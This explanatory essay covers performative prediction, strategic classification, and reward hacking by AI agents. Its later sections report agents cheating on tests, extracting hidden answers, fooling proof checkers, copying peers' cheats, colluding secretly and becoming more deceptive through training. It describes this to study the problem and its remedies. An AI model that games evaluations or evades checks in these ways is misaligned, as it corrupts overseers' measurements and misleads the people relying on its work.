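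Suppose the last retraining changed the model by d. The data then moved by at most εd, which changed the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. The slope at the current model was zero on the old data, so it is now at most βεd. Because the loss is strongly convex, the new minimum is within (εβ/γ)d of the current model. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining therefore changes the model by at most that fraction of the previous change.

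An example with one variable can show both outcomes. Suppose an app predicts the travel time θ on a road, in minutes, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is long. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem guarantees convergence if ε is below 1.

| Times retrained | Prediction if the actual time is 45 − 0.5θ | Prediction if it is 75 − 1.5θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 29 | 27 |
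| 2 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 29.75 | 23.25 |
| 4 | 30.13 | 40.13 |

In both cases a prediction of 30 minutes would come true, but only the first app reaches that prediction. On a real road, the second app's swings would eventually stop growing, since no journey takes less than zero minutes, but its predictions would keep alternating between too high and too low.

Without strong convexity, even a very weak response can prevent convergence. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ with ε > 0, and the loss is yθ. If y is positive, the best choice is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the best choice becomes θ = 1, which makes y positive again. θ therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

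### Prices of 4 and 30/7

For the two shops, the deployed model is the first shop's price p, the data are the rival's prices r, and the loss is minus the first shop's takings. The rival responds with its best price, (12 + p)/4, so ε is 1/4. The slope of the loss is 4p − 12 − r, so γ is 4 and β, for changes in the rival's price, is 1. Each retraining therefore reduces the gap between the first shop's price and the stable price of 4 to a sixteenth of its previous size.

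The optimal price is the Stackelberg price of 30/7, or about 4.29. Moving there from 4 would cost the shop 0.16 a week if the rival kept its price the same. But the rival raises its price in response, which earns the shop an extra 0.31 a week, so the gain from steering the rival exceeds the loss from the worse fit.

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. For prices up to 6, this bound is 0.75, and the actual distance is 0.29.

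The shop can tell from its own records at a price of 4 that 4 is stable, because no other price would have earned more against the rival's price of 4. It cannot tell from them whether 4 is optimal, because that requires knowing how every other model would do on the data it would produce, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain. Trying models at random could be expensive, but a limit on sensitivity narrows the search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm that Jagadeesan and colleagues built on this idea in 2022. Suppose the shop knows its demand equation and that the rival moves its price by at most 0.25 for every 1 that the shop moves its own. If the shop charged 6, the rival would charge at most 4.5 and the shop would earn at most 27. That is less than it earns at 4, so it can rule out 6 without trying it. The same calculation rules out every price below 3.56 or above 4.57.

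### When no single model is stable

Many institutions act on a prediction only if it passes a cutoff, so a small change in the model can cause a large change in the data. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. Suppose the pupils in one group will all drop out unless they get help, and the school helps them if their predicted risk is above ½. If the model predicts a risk of 1, they all get help and graduate. Retraining on that year's data gives a prediction of 0, so the next year's pupils in the group get no help and all drop out. The predictions alternate between 1 and 0, and no prediction is stable.

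Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by letting the institution choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. This is very close to having no external regret. They prove that if an algorithm chooses models θ₁ to θ_T and has regret R, then drawing one of those models at random is stable to within R/T on average. The theorem requires the loss to be bounded but assumes nothing about how people respond.

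The proof is short because external regret is calculated with the data held fixed. After each deployment, the algorithm receives data from the distribution that its model produced. Low regret means that no fixed model would have done much better on that data, which, apart from sampling noise, is the definition of a stable mixture. In the school example, starting from a prediction of 0 and retraining on all past years gives predictions of 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on. The predictions approach ½, and the school helps the pupils every other year.

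Half of the pupils still drop out. The performatively optimal prediction is ½, with a loss of ¼, and under it the school never helps anyone. If the model predicts 1, every pupil graduates, but the loss is the largest possible. Accuracy is also a proxy, so a school that wants its pupils to graduate should not choose its model by performative risk alone.

Randomizing also avoids a hard computation. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2026 that when εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, even though such a model exists.

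Each new model costs money to deploy, however, and a large platform might manage only a few dozen deployments a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number needed to about d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε now stands for the permitted distance from stability. Their algorithm uses the data from each deployment to rule out part of the space of models. With ten parameters and an ε of 0.001, it needs about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, while the general guarantee for gradient descent with convex losses would require about a million. They also prove that, for small ε, no method can do much better against the worst possible responses. If εβ/γ (with ε in its earlier sense) is at most 1, the institution does not need to randomize, because the average of the models in the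 mixture is itself stable.

### Several predictors at once

Repeated retraining may fail to converge when two institutions do it, even if it would converge for either one alone. Suppose two apps predict the travel time on the same road, and the actual time is 75 − 0.75θ₁ − 0.75θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are their predictions. If the second app always predicted 30, the first could also reach 30 by retraining repeatedly, because a change in its prediction changes the actual time by only 0.75 times as much. But if both retrain on the same data, they make the same predictions, the actual time becomes 75 − 1.5θ, and the predictions diverge as in the table above.

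Piliouras and Yu showed in 2023 that several learners predicting the same outcome can go from stable to chaotic behaviour if they update too aggressively. Tiny differences in their starting predictions then lead to very different paths, so the predictions can't be forecast far ahead. Farina and Perdomo's theorem on mixtures still applies. If every learner has low regret, their average joint behaviour is stable for each of them, much as the average play of low-regret players in a game approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium even if their current strategies cycle.

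### A lending threshold

Loan applicants respond to the bank's rule deliberately. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which an institution publishes a rule and people then change their features, at a cost, to pass. Acceptance is worth 1 to them and rejection −1, so they make the change only if it costs less than 2. The change does not affect what the institution wants to find out.

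Suppose 100 applicants have credit scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and only those who start with at least 60 will repay. A loan is worth 200 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 10, perhaps in fees to a credit repair firm. Applicants will therefore buy up to 20 points if that gets them a loan.

| Published threshold | Lowest original score that gets a loan | Bad loans | Reliable applicants refused | Spending by reliable applicants |
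|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| 80 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 90 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 2,000 |

The bank makes no mistakes with a cutoff of 80, which is the true cutoff of 60 plus 20, the most points an applicant would buy to get a loan. But the 20 reliable applicants who start between 60 and 80 must spend an average of 100 each to reach it. They would get the same loans without spending anything if nobody could buy points. Researchers use the term "social burden" for the amount a rule makes qualified people spend to be accepted.

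A bank that retrains without anticipating the response does worse. At a threshold of 60, the applicants who started between 40 and 60 all raise their scores to exactly 60. They default, so the bank raises the threshold a little, and it keeps doing this until the threshold reaches 70. The applicants at exactly 70 now include ten who will repay and ten who won't, so refusing them all would cause as many mistakes as it prevented. If the bank weighs both kinds of mistake equally, 70 is stable, and the bank keeps making ten bad loans a year. The optimal threshold of 80 is the bank's Stackelberg strategy.

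Applicants usually face different costs. Suppose half of them must pay 20 for each point, so they can afford only 10 points. At a threshold of 80, the bank refuses five reliable applicants from this half. At 70, it accepts them but makes five bad loans to applicants who pay less for points. Every threshold between 70 and 80 produces five mistakes in total, so the choice of threshold within this range affects only who suffers from them.

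Hardt and colleagues show that an institution can find a nearly optimal rule efficiently when a single scale determines the cost of any change, as with the points here. The best rule is then a threshold on that scale. For general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. Some lenders keep their rules secret instead, but rules leak, outsiders can infer them from decisions, and the law sometimes requires disclosure.

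### Gaming and improvement

Now suppose the cheapest way to gain points is to pay off old debts, and that doing so makes people able to repay a new loan. With a threshold of 60, the 20 applicants who raise their scores will all repay. The bank has no reason to set the threshold at 80, which would only make reliable applicants spend money to qualify.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference with a counterfactual. Let Y be the quality that the institution cares about and f the scoring rule. The improvement that the rule brings about is

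I(f) = average Y after people respond to f − average Y if they had not responded.

The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. Because the definition uses averages, a rule still counts as encouraging improvement when most people game it and a few improve a lot.

Records alone may be unable to tell which kind of response a rule will produce. Suppose a bank has 100 past borrowers.

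| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Had savings | 40 | 10 |
| No savings | 10 | 40 |

Two different worlds could produce the same table. In one, having savings makes people better able to repay, so if the bank rewards savings and everyone builds them up, the number who repay rises from 50 to 80. In the other, reliable people both save and repay, but savings have no effect on repayment. If everyone saves in that world, perhaps by moving borrowed money into an account for a month, 50 still repay.

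Miller and colleagues show that a rule need not be limited to features that cause the desired outcome. For example, an exam mark does not cause knowledge, but rewarding marks increases knowledge if studying is the easiest way to raise them. If cheating is easier, rewarding marks does not have this effect. The institution therefore has to consider how difficult each option is for people as well as its effects.

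### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone with a general method for designing scores that reward improvement could use it to discover causes. Causal discovery here means finding the direction of the arrows in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B says that A directly affects B. The argument rests on these premises:

1. We know which features are directly linked but not which way the arrows point. There are no causal loops, and the unmeasured influences on different features are independent of one another.
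2. If an arrow runs from A to B, there is some way of changing A, which may depend on a person's other features, that raises B on average.
3. People respond to a score at least approximately in their own interest.
4. The general method takes any joint distribution of features and outcomes, along with any costs of changing the features. It returns a score with positive improvement, or reports that none exists.

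To find the direction of the link between savings and repayment, we give the method repayment as the outcome and set the costs so that only changes to savings are worth making. If savings affect repayment, then by premise 2 some change in savings would raise it. A score can reward that change, so the method must return a score. If repayment affects savings instead, changing savings cannot affect repayment, because that would require a causal loop. The method must then report failure. The result therefore shows the direction of the link, and we can find the direction of every other link by repeating the test once for each.

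Records of features and outcomes generally cannot settle these directions, as the two worlds with the same table showed. A method therefore needs causal information from beyond those records to satisfy premise 4 in general. Earlier research avoided the problem by assuming that people's costs rise with their true improvement, but Miller and colleagues prove that specifying such costs also requires knowing which changes are true improvements.

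Premise 2 can fail. If extra savings make half of all borrowers more likely to repay and the other half equally less likely, and nobody can tell the two groups apart, savings affect repayment but no reward for saving can raise average repayment. Miller and colleagues show that the premise holds for a broad class of models in which random influences add to the effects of other features.

### How much causal knowledge a score needs

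The theorem concerns a method that works for every outcome and every set of costs, but a bank needs only one score. If it knows that paying off debts helps people repay a loan and that nobody can easily fake doing so, it can reward paying off debts and ignore the rest of the causal graph. Even if the score succeeds, the bank may not learn which change helped. If applicants responded by saving more, paying off debts and moving to cheaper flats, a rise in repayment would show only that some part of this response worked. Miller and colleagues say their results are not hardness results as such, and conclude only that designing incentives without some sort of causal reasoning is unlikely to succeed.

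An institution could also run an experiment. The bank could announce the reward for savings in half its branches, chosen at random, and compare how many applicants repay. This measures I(f) directly, without a causal graph, because improvement is the average effect on Y of exposing people to the score. It is consistent with the theorem, since an experiment is one way to get the causal information that the theorem shows is necessary. But the experiment tests only the score the bank used, during the period of the trial. The result might not hold if a firm began selling temporary savings balances the following year.

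Experiments can be useful for ordinary predictions too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss when an institution can learn from past data how its predictions affect outcomes. It has to record the predictions, and it helps if they contained some randomness. If a lender makes the same prediction for every borrower with the same file, it may be unable to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the file's contents.

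Calling a change gaming or improvement can also be a moral judgement. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the terms usually reflect what is good or bad for whoever operates the system, and they cite an argument by Burrell and colleagues that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them. In the example with the lending threshold of 80, an applicant with an original score of 70 will repay, but she gets a loan only if she buys ten points, which doesn't change her ability to repay. By the formal definition she is gaming the score, though most people would say she has done nothing wrong. The definition also depends on the choice of Y. A bank that measures profit from interest instead of repayment might count taking on a larger debt as improvement.

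### Responses to real scores

There is much less field evidence than theory. The clearest example of a prediction with consequences comes from Wisconsin, where public schools use predicted chances of graduation to decide which pupils need help. Farina and Perdomo cite an evaluation in which pupils just below the cutoff for being flagged were more likely to graduate than those just above it. Pupils close to the cutoff are otherwise much alike, so this difference would suggest that being flagged affected whether they graduated. But Farina and Perdomo give neither the size of the difference nor a margin of error.

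Miller and colleagues point to several incentive schemes that failed. They cite a study by Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016) as evidence that rewarding workers for punctuality does not raise productivity, although the idea sounds sensible. They also cite research on Britain's old window tax, which treated windows as a sign of wealth and led owners to brick them up. These cases show that people can respond to measures in ways the designers did not want, but a list of failures cannot show how often that happens because it leaves out the schemes that worked.

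Tests of strategic classification have mostly combined real data with simulated responses. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but calculated how borrowers would change their features. Hardt and colleagues used spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and estimated how hard it would be for spammers to alter them. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when there was little gaming and their model of this difficulty was partly wrong. The experiment supports the method if spammers respond roughly as assumed, but it doesn't test whether they do.

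The standard model may not describe people in general. It assumes that every applicant within 20 points of the threshold moves exactly to it and that nobody else moves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that such sharp jumps often don't match real behaviour, and that a stable rule may no longer exist if some people do not respond strategically. In the lending example, an applicant with a score of 70 who never hears about the threshold of 80, or refuses to buy points, does not get the loan.

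## Agents that raise their score without doing the task

Reward hacking occurs when an AI agent raises its own score in ways that do not serve the goal the score was meant to measure. For example, an agent scored on passing tests can find out the expected answers and return those instead of writing code that works. This differs from outside applicants gaming a bank's published lending threshold, because the agent's score also determines which of its habits training strengthens.

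### The four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives four reasons why selecting for a measure can stop it from tracking a goal. Each can affect a shop owner who wants high takings.

The regressional form comes from luck. Suppose the long-run weekly takings of different pricing programs average 30 with a standard deviation of 2, and luck adds an error with the same standard deviation to any single week. If both follow a normal distribution, a program that takes in 36 in a trial week will average only 33 a week afterwards. Choosing the program with the highest score is still the owner's best option, but she should expect its later takings to fall short of that score.

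The extremal form appears when selection pushes the measure outside the range anyone has observed. Suppose the rival charges 4 and the owner has tried prices of 1, 2 and 3, which brought in 14, 24 and 30. Takings rose with each increase, so she starts judging her program by the price it charges. The program raises the price to 8 and sells nothing.

In the causal form, the measure and the goal rise together only because something else raises both. One example is the owner who judged her program by units sold. A rival's higher prices had raised both her sales and her revenue, but her program raised sales to 16 units by cutting the price to zero, so her revenue was zero.

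The adversarial form requires someone with a different goal. Suppose two vendors offer the owner their pricing programs, and she buys the one with the higher takings in a trial week. The first program takes in 32 and the second 28. The second vendor sends friends to buy 8 worth of goods, so his program appears to take in 36. He gets the contract, and she then takes in 28 a week instead of 32.

A remedy for one form may do little for another. A second trial week would reduce the effect of luck, so a program averaging 36 over both weeks could be expected to take in 34, but it would cost the dishonest vendor only another 8. The forms can also overlap. An agent that edits the file with its test results has cut the causal link between its work and its score, and if it did so to get the score, it is also an adversary.

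### When a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy score and lower the expected value of the goal. In symbols, there are two available policies π and π' with

J_proxy(π') > J_proxy(π) and J_goal(π') < J_goal(π).

Suppose a shop robot can serve customers, tidy shelves or stand idle. An hour of serving is worth 2 to the owner, an hour of tidying 1 and an hour of idling 0. The proxy gives 1 for an hour of serving and 0 for tidying or idling. If the robot must stick to one activity, the proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks two activities in the wrong order. This changes if the robot can divide its time between activities.

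| Policy | Value to the owner per hour | Proxy score per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Serve 40%, tidy 60% | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Serve 50%, idle 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Changing from the first policy to the second raises the score and harms the owner, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal case. If an agent can choose any mixture of actions, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does. This is because expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore has one direction, in the space of these frequencies, in which the total rises fastest. If the proxy and the goal have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. When the agent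 has only a finite list of policies, as with the robot that must stick to one activity, there are unhackable proxies that differ from the goal.

The definition is strict, however. In this example, serving all the time earns the highest proxy score and is also what the owner wants most. A hackable proxy can therefore lead to the best policy, although the agent may pass through worse ones on the way.

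### Effort moves to what is measured

Economists reached a similar conclusion about employees. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) asked how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose an assistant works eight hours a day and doesn't mind whether she serves customers or looks after the stock. On a flat wage, she divides her time as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small commission on sales, serving customers pays more than looking after the stock, so she spends all eight hours serving. An owner who needs both jobs done may do better without a commission.

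A flat wage has no equivalent in reinforcement learning, because a policy that earns the same reward whatever it does learns nothing. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI agents with these assumptions:

1. The quality of an agent's work has several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation covers only some of them.
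3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited amount of effort, and extra effort on any one dimension brings diminishing returns.

The agent behaves as if it gave each measured dimension a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, and each unmeasured one a weight of (1 − λ)w. Here w is the dimension's value to the designer and r is the reward for it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's goal, drives the agent's behaviour.

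Suppose there are two dimensions, each with w = 1, and the evaluation measures only the first, with r = 1. The agent has 100 units of effort, and quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives the highest total quality, 14.1. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends 80 units on the measured dimension and 20 on the other, and total quality is 13.4. With λ at 0.9, it spends 99 and 1, and total quality is 10.9.

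Wang and Huang prove that under these assumptions, whatever the training method, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions and total quality falls short of the best possible. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium and not a bug that engineers can correct. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because it doesn't determine the size of the loss, which was only 5% in the first case, and training might reduce λ. Putting too little effort into clarity is also very different from stealing the answers.

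They propose an index for predicting distortion, the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's. According to one of their corollaries, an agent puts too little effort into a measured dimension if that dimension's index is below 1. The example contradicts this, because distortion depends on how the indices compare with one another. With r at 0.8 and λ at 0.5, the measured dimension's index is 0.9, but the agent still spends 76 units on it instead of 50 because the other dimension's index is only 0.5.

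A second theorem concerns agents that use many tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality and that a fixed share of tool pairs add one each, since an agent can use two tools correctly and still combine them badly. If a tenth of pairs matter, 10 tools give 14.5 dimensions and 100 tools give 595. An evaluation with one check per tool would cover 69% of the dimensions in the first case and 17% in the second. The result assumes that every dimension needs its own check, but a single test of whether the finished product works may cover many pairs at once.

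### How often agents cheat

During evaluations in 2026, some agents broke out of their test environments and attacked outside systems. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents built on language models cheat when they get the chance. Each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, and most contain a planted clue that leads to the answer. In one task, the agent competes in a tournament to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image file contains a pointer to the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to read the coordinates counts as cheating. In another, the agent has to design a protein for a manager who is assessing its abilities, and a colleague's designs are stored elsewhere on the disk.

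The nine agents' average cheating rates across ten categories of task ranged from 11% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5) to 78% (xAI's Grok 4.7). These averages include one category scored by how far an agent shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion, rather than by how often it cheats. Rates varied widely between tasks. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every episode of professional knowledge work but in only 2% of board games.

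Phan and colleagues then added a short reminder to the prompt.

| Agent | Original prompt | Told to do its own work | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

One sentence in the prompt removed most of GPT-6 Astra's cheating. The software that connects a model to its tools also affected the results. Muse Spark's average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97% when the researchers replaced its maker's software with a general-purpose program. A cheating rate therefore depends on the prompt and tools as well as the model.

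These rates also come from unusual conditions, since in several tasks no honest answer could pass. The checker for a jigsaw puzzle rejected the true number of pieces, and the checker for the protein task accepted only the planted designs. Agents that kept working honestly failed repeatedly. The definition of cheating also combines acts of different seriousness. It includes running a calculation in an interview that forbids code, and opening the first lines of an answer file, even if the agent reports doing so. On the other hand, a low rate means only that an agent did not take the opportunities the researchers had planted.

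### What cheating does to measurements of ability

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected cheating while estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated such attempts.

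| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

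Benchmarks can be easy to game. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at Berkeley built an agent to exploit how eight benchmarks for AI agents award points. It scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks. Like the wins against KataGo, these scores are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, so OSWorld may be no harder to exploit than the others. Because the team designed its agent to cheat, its scores cannot be used to estimate how much of any published score came from cheating.

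### How cheating spreads

Agents that work in teams often read each other's work, so one agent can learn to cheat from another. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. One agent discovered that it could fool the proof checker by redefining mathematical symbols so that a hard statement became trivially true. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents learned the trick. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* classifies 9% of the agents as dismissing the rules outright and another 5% as converts. Other agents checked suspicious proofs and filed complaints.

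A single run cannot show why agents copied the trick. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied what agents saw in 17 preregistered experiments. These included about 20,000 agent sessions, mostly with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the problem.

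Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

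When the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The difference was smaller in another experiment with the same model, where 96% cheated with an accepted cheat in the record and 44% cheated without one. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

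There are at least two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, or the record may supply a method that works. The experiments give some support to both. Removing the sentence about acceptance from a record that contained a cheat reduced copying from 81 of 84 agents to 68 of 84, so approval had some effect, but most agents still copied without it.

Vaid also placed 256 agents in each of 12 networks, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no label showed that the system had accepted anything. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

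Hearing that another agent cheated affects agents much less than seeing a cheat that worked. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave impossible coding tasks to 420 teams of three agents, using seven models. Every agent had read that this was its fourth attempt and that the team lead had criticised the first three. A scripted fourth member of each team posted that it had cheated, posted that it had reported the problem, or stayed silent. The agents cheated in 66.2% of cases after a confession, 55.7% after an honest report and 62.9% after silence. Compared with silence, a confession raised the rate by about 3 percentage points and an honest report lowered it by about 7. The agents had different tasks and couldn't copy the scripted member's code, which may explain some of the contrast with Vaid's results. Agents with a silent fourth member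 also cheated so often that there was less room for an increase.

### Whether competition adds to the pressure

The two vendors show how competition could encourage cheating. Suppose both programs now take in 32, the contract is worth 20 to whichever vendor wins it, and either vendor can spend 8 on false sales. If the scores are equal, the owner tosses a coin. The table gives one vendor's average profit.

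| | Other vendor is honest | Other vendor cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 0 |
| Cheats | 12 | 2 |

Each vendor does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up with 2 instead of 10. If the owner bought every program that took in at least 30, neither would have a reason to cheat. But if she required 35, even a vendor with no competitor would cheat. Competition creates pressure to cheat here because it raises the standard above what honest work can reach, and a high fixed requirement can do the same.

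An experiment by Phan and colleagues fits this explanation. In a chess task, they told each agent that they wanted to measure its ability to beat the best chess algorithms. GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted a chess engine in 90% of games. When the prompt instead referred to its chess ability with other players, the rate fell to 15%. For Claude Fable 5.1, it fell from 30% to zero. Each condition had only twenty games. The agents faced an opponent in both conditions, so competition alone cannot explain the difference.

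Agents also take unfair advantages in games against each other. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, offered agents a tool for colluding secretly in a bluffing game and in a game about managing a shared resource. The agents used the tool when it gave them an advantage, even though Zeng and Rudzicz had described it as unfair and harmful to others.

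*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides the best-known evidence about competition in training. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated readers chose between them. One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the messages most readers preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the readers thought. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version and used another model to look for harmful content.

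In the table, a gain of 6.26 means that readers preferred the trained model's message 56.26% of the time. False claims are misrepresentation for sales and disinformation for elections and social media. The last column covers populist rhetoric for elections and encouragement of harmful behaviour for social media. Both harm columns give the percentage of messages that contained the harm before and after training.

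| Task | Model and method | Gain in win rate | False claims | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection | 0.08 | 0.91 → 1.43 | – |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91 → 1.27 | – |
| Sales | Llama, rejection | 6.26 | 2.28 → 2.41 | – |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28 → 2.60 | – |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection | 2.41 | 5.70 → 6.97 | 26.69 → 30.01 |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 3.04 | 5.70 → 7.23 | 26.69 → 29.87 |
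| Elections | Llama, rejection | 4.16 | 5.08 → 6.41 | 23.02 → 24.45 |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.87 | 5.08 → 6.41 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection | 5.44 | 1.66 → 3.97 | 1.60 → 1.69 |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.51 | 1.66 → 4.79 | 1.60 → 1.86 |
| Social media | Llama, rejection | 2.82 | 7.78 → 6.64 | 0.98 → 1.24 |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.43 | 7.78 → 5.53 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

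The paper's abstract is more dramatic than these rows because it combines figures from different runs for sales and elections. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where deceptive marketing rose 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from Llama with text feedback, where sales increased 5.9%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain of 4.9 with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism, but Qwen's own gain in that run was 2.4. The social media figures, a gain of 7.5 with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single run.

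Large relative increases can also start from a low base. Qwen's misrepresentation rose 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,000 to 14, while its sales barely rose. Llama's disinformation on social media fell under both methods while its win rate rose. Most of the harms still increased, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The gains also extended from simulated readers to human participants, who in a test chose product descriptions from Llama trained with text feedback 56% of the time.

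But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, and their main results include no model trained without a contest between messages. Training on any text that readers like might have had the same effect. Repeating the experiment with readers rating one message at a time would help to separate the two explanations.

### Remedies

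Vaid suggests that a system accept work only if it passes tests the agents cannot see. Such tests catch code that just returns the expected answers for visible inputs, but they are hard to keep hidden. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. An agent can even work out hidden answers from an ordinary score. If it learns its total after each submission to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, it can recover the whole answer key in about 100 submissions by changing one answer at a time.

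In Wang and Huang's model, adding metrics improves the overall result but reduces the agent's effort on whatever remains unmeasured. Suppose the work has three equally valuable dimensions, with λ at 0.5 and the other numbers as before. If the evaluation measures one dimension, the agent spends about 67 units of effort on it and 17 on each of the others. If it measures two, the agent spends about 44 on each of them and 11 on the third. Total quality rises from 16.3 to 16.7, but anyone who cares mainly about the third dimension is worse off.

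Changing the metric could avoid this. If the evaluator measures one dimension at random after the agent has finished, every dimension has the same expected reward, and the agent has no reason to favour any of them. This works only if the agent cannot predict the choice and the evaluator can measure every dimension at least occasionally. It also makes scores from different periods harder to compare. The experiments above did not test this method.

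Audits have had mixed results. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A note that an audit had overturned an accepted cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. Telling agents they are being watched can also fail. Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor would review the chat, and those teams discussed their tasks twice as often as the others, although they had been instructed not to.

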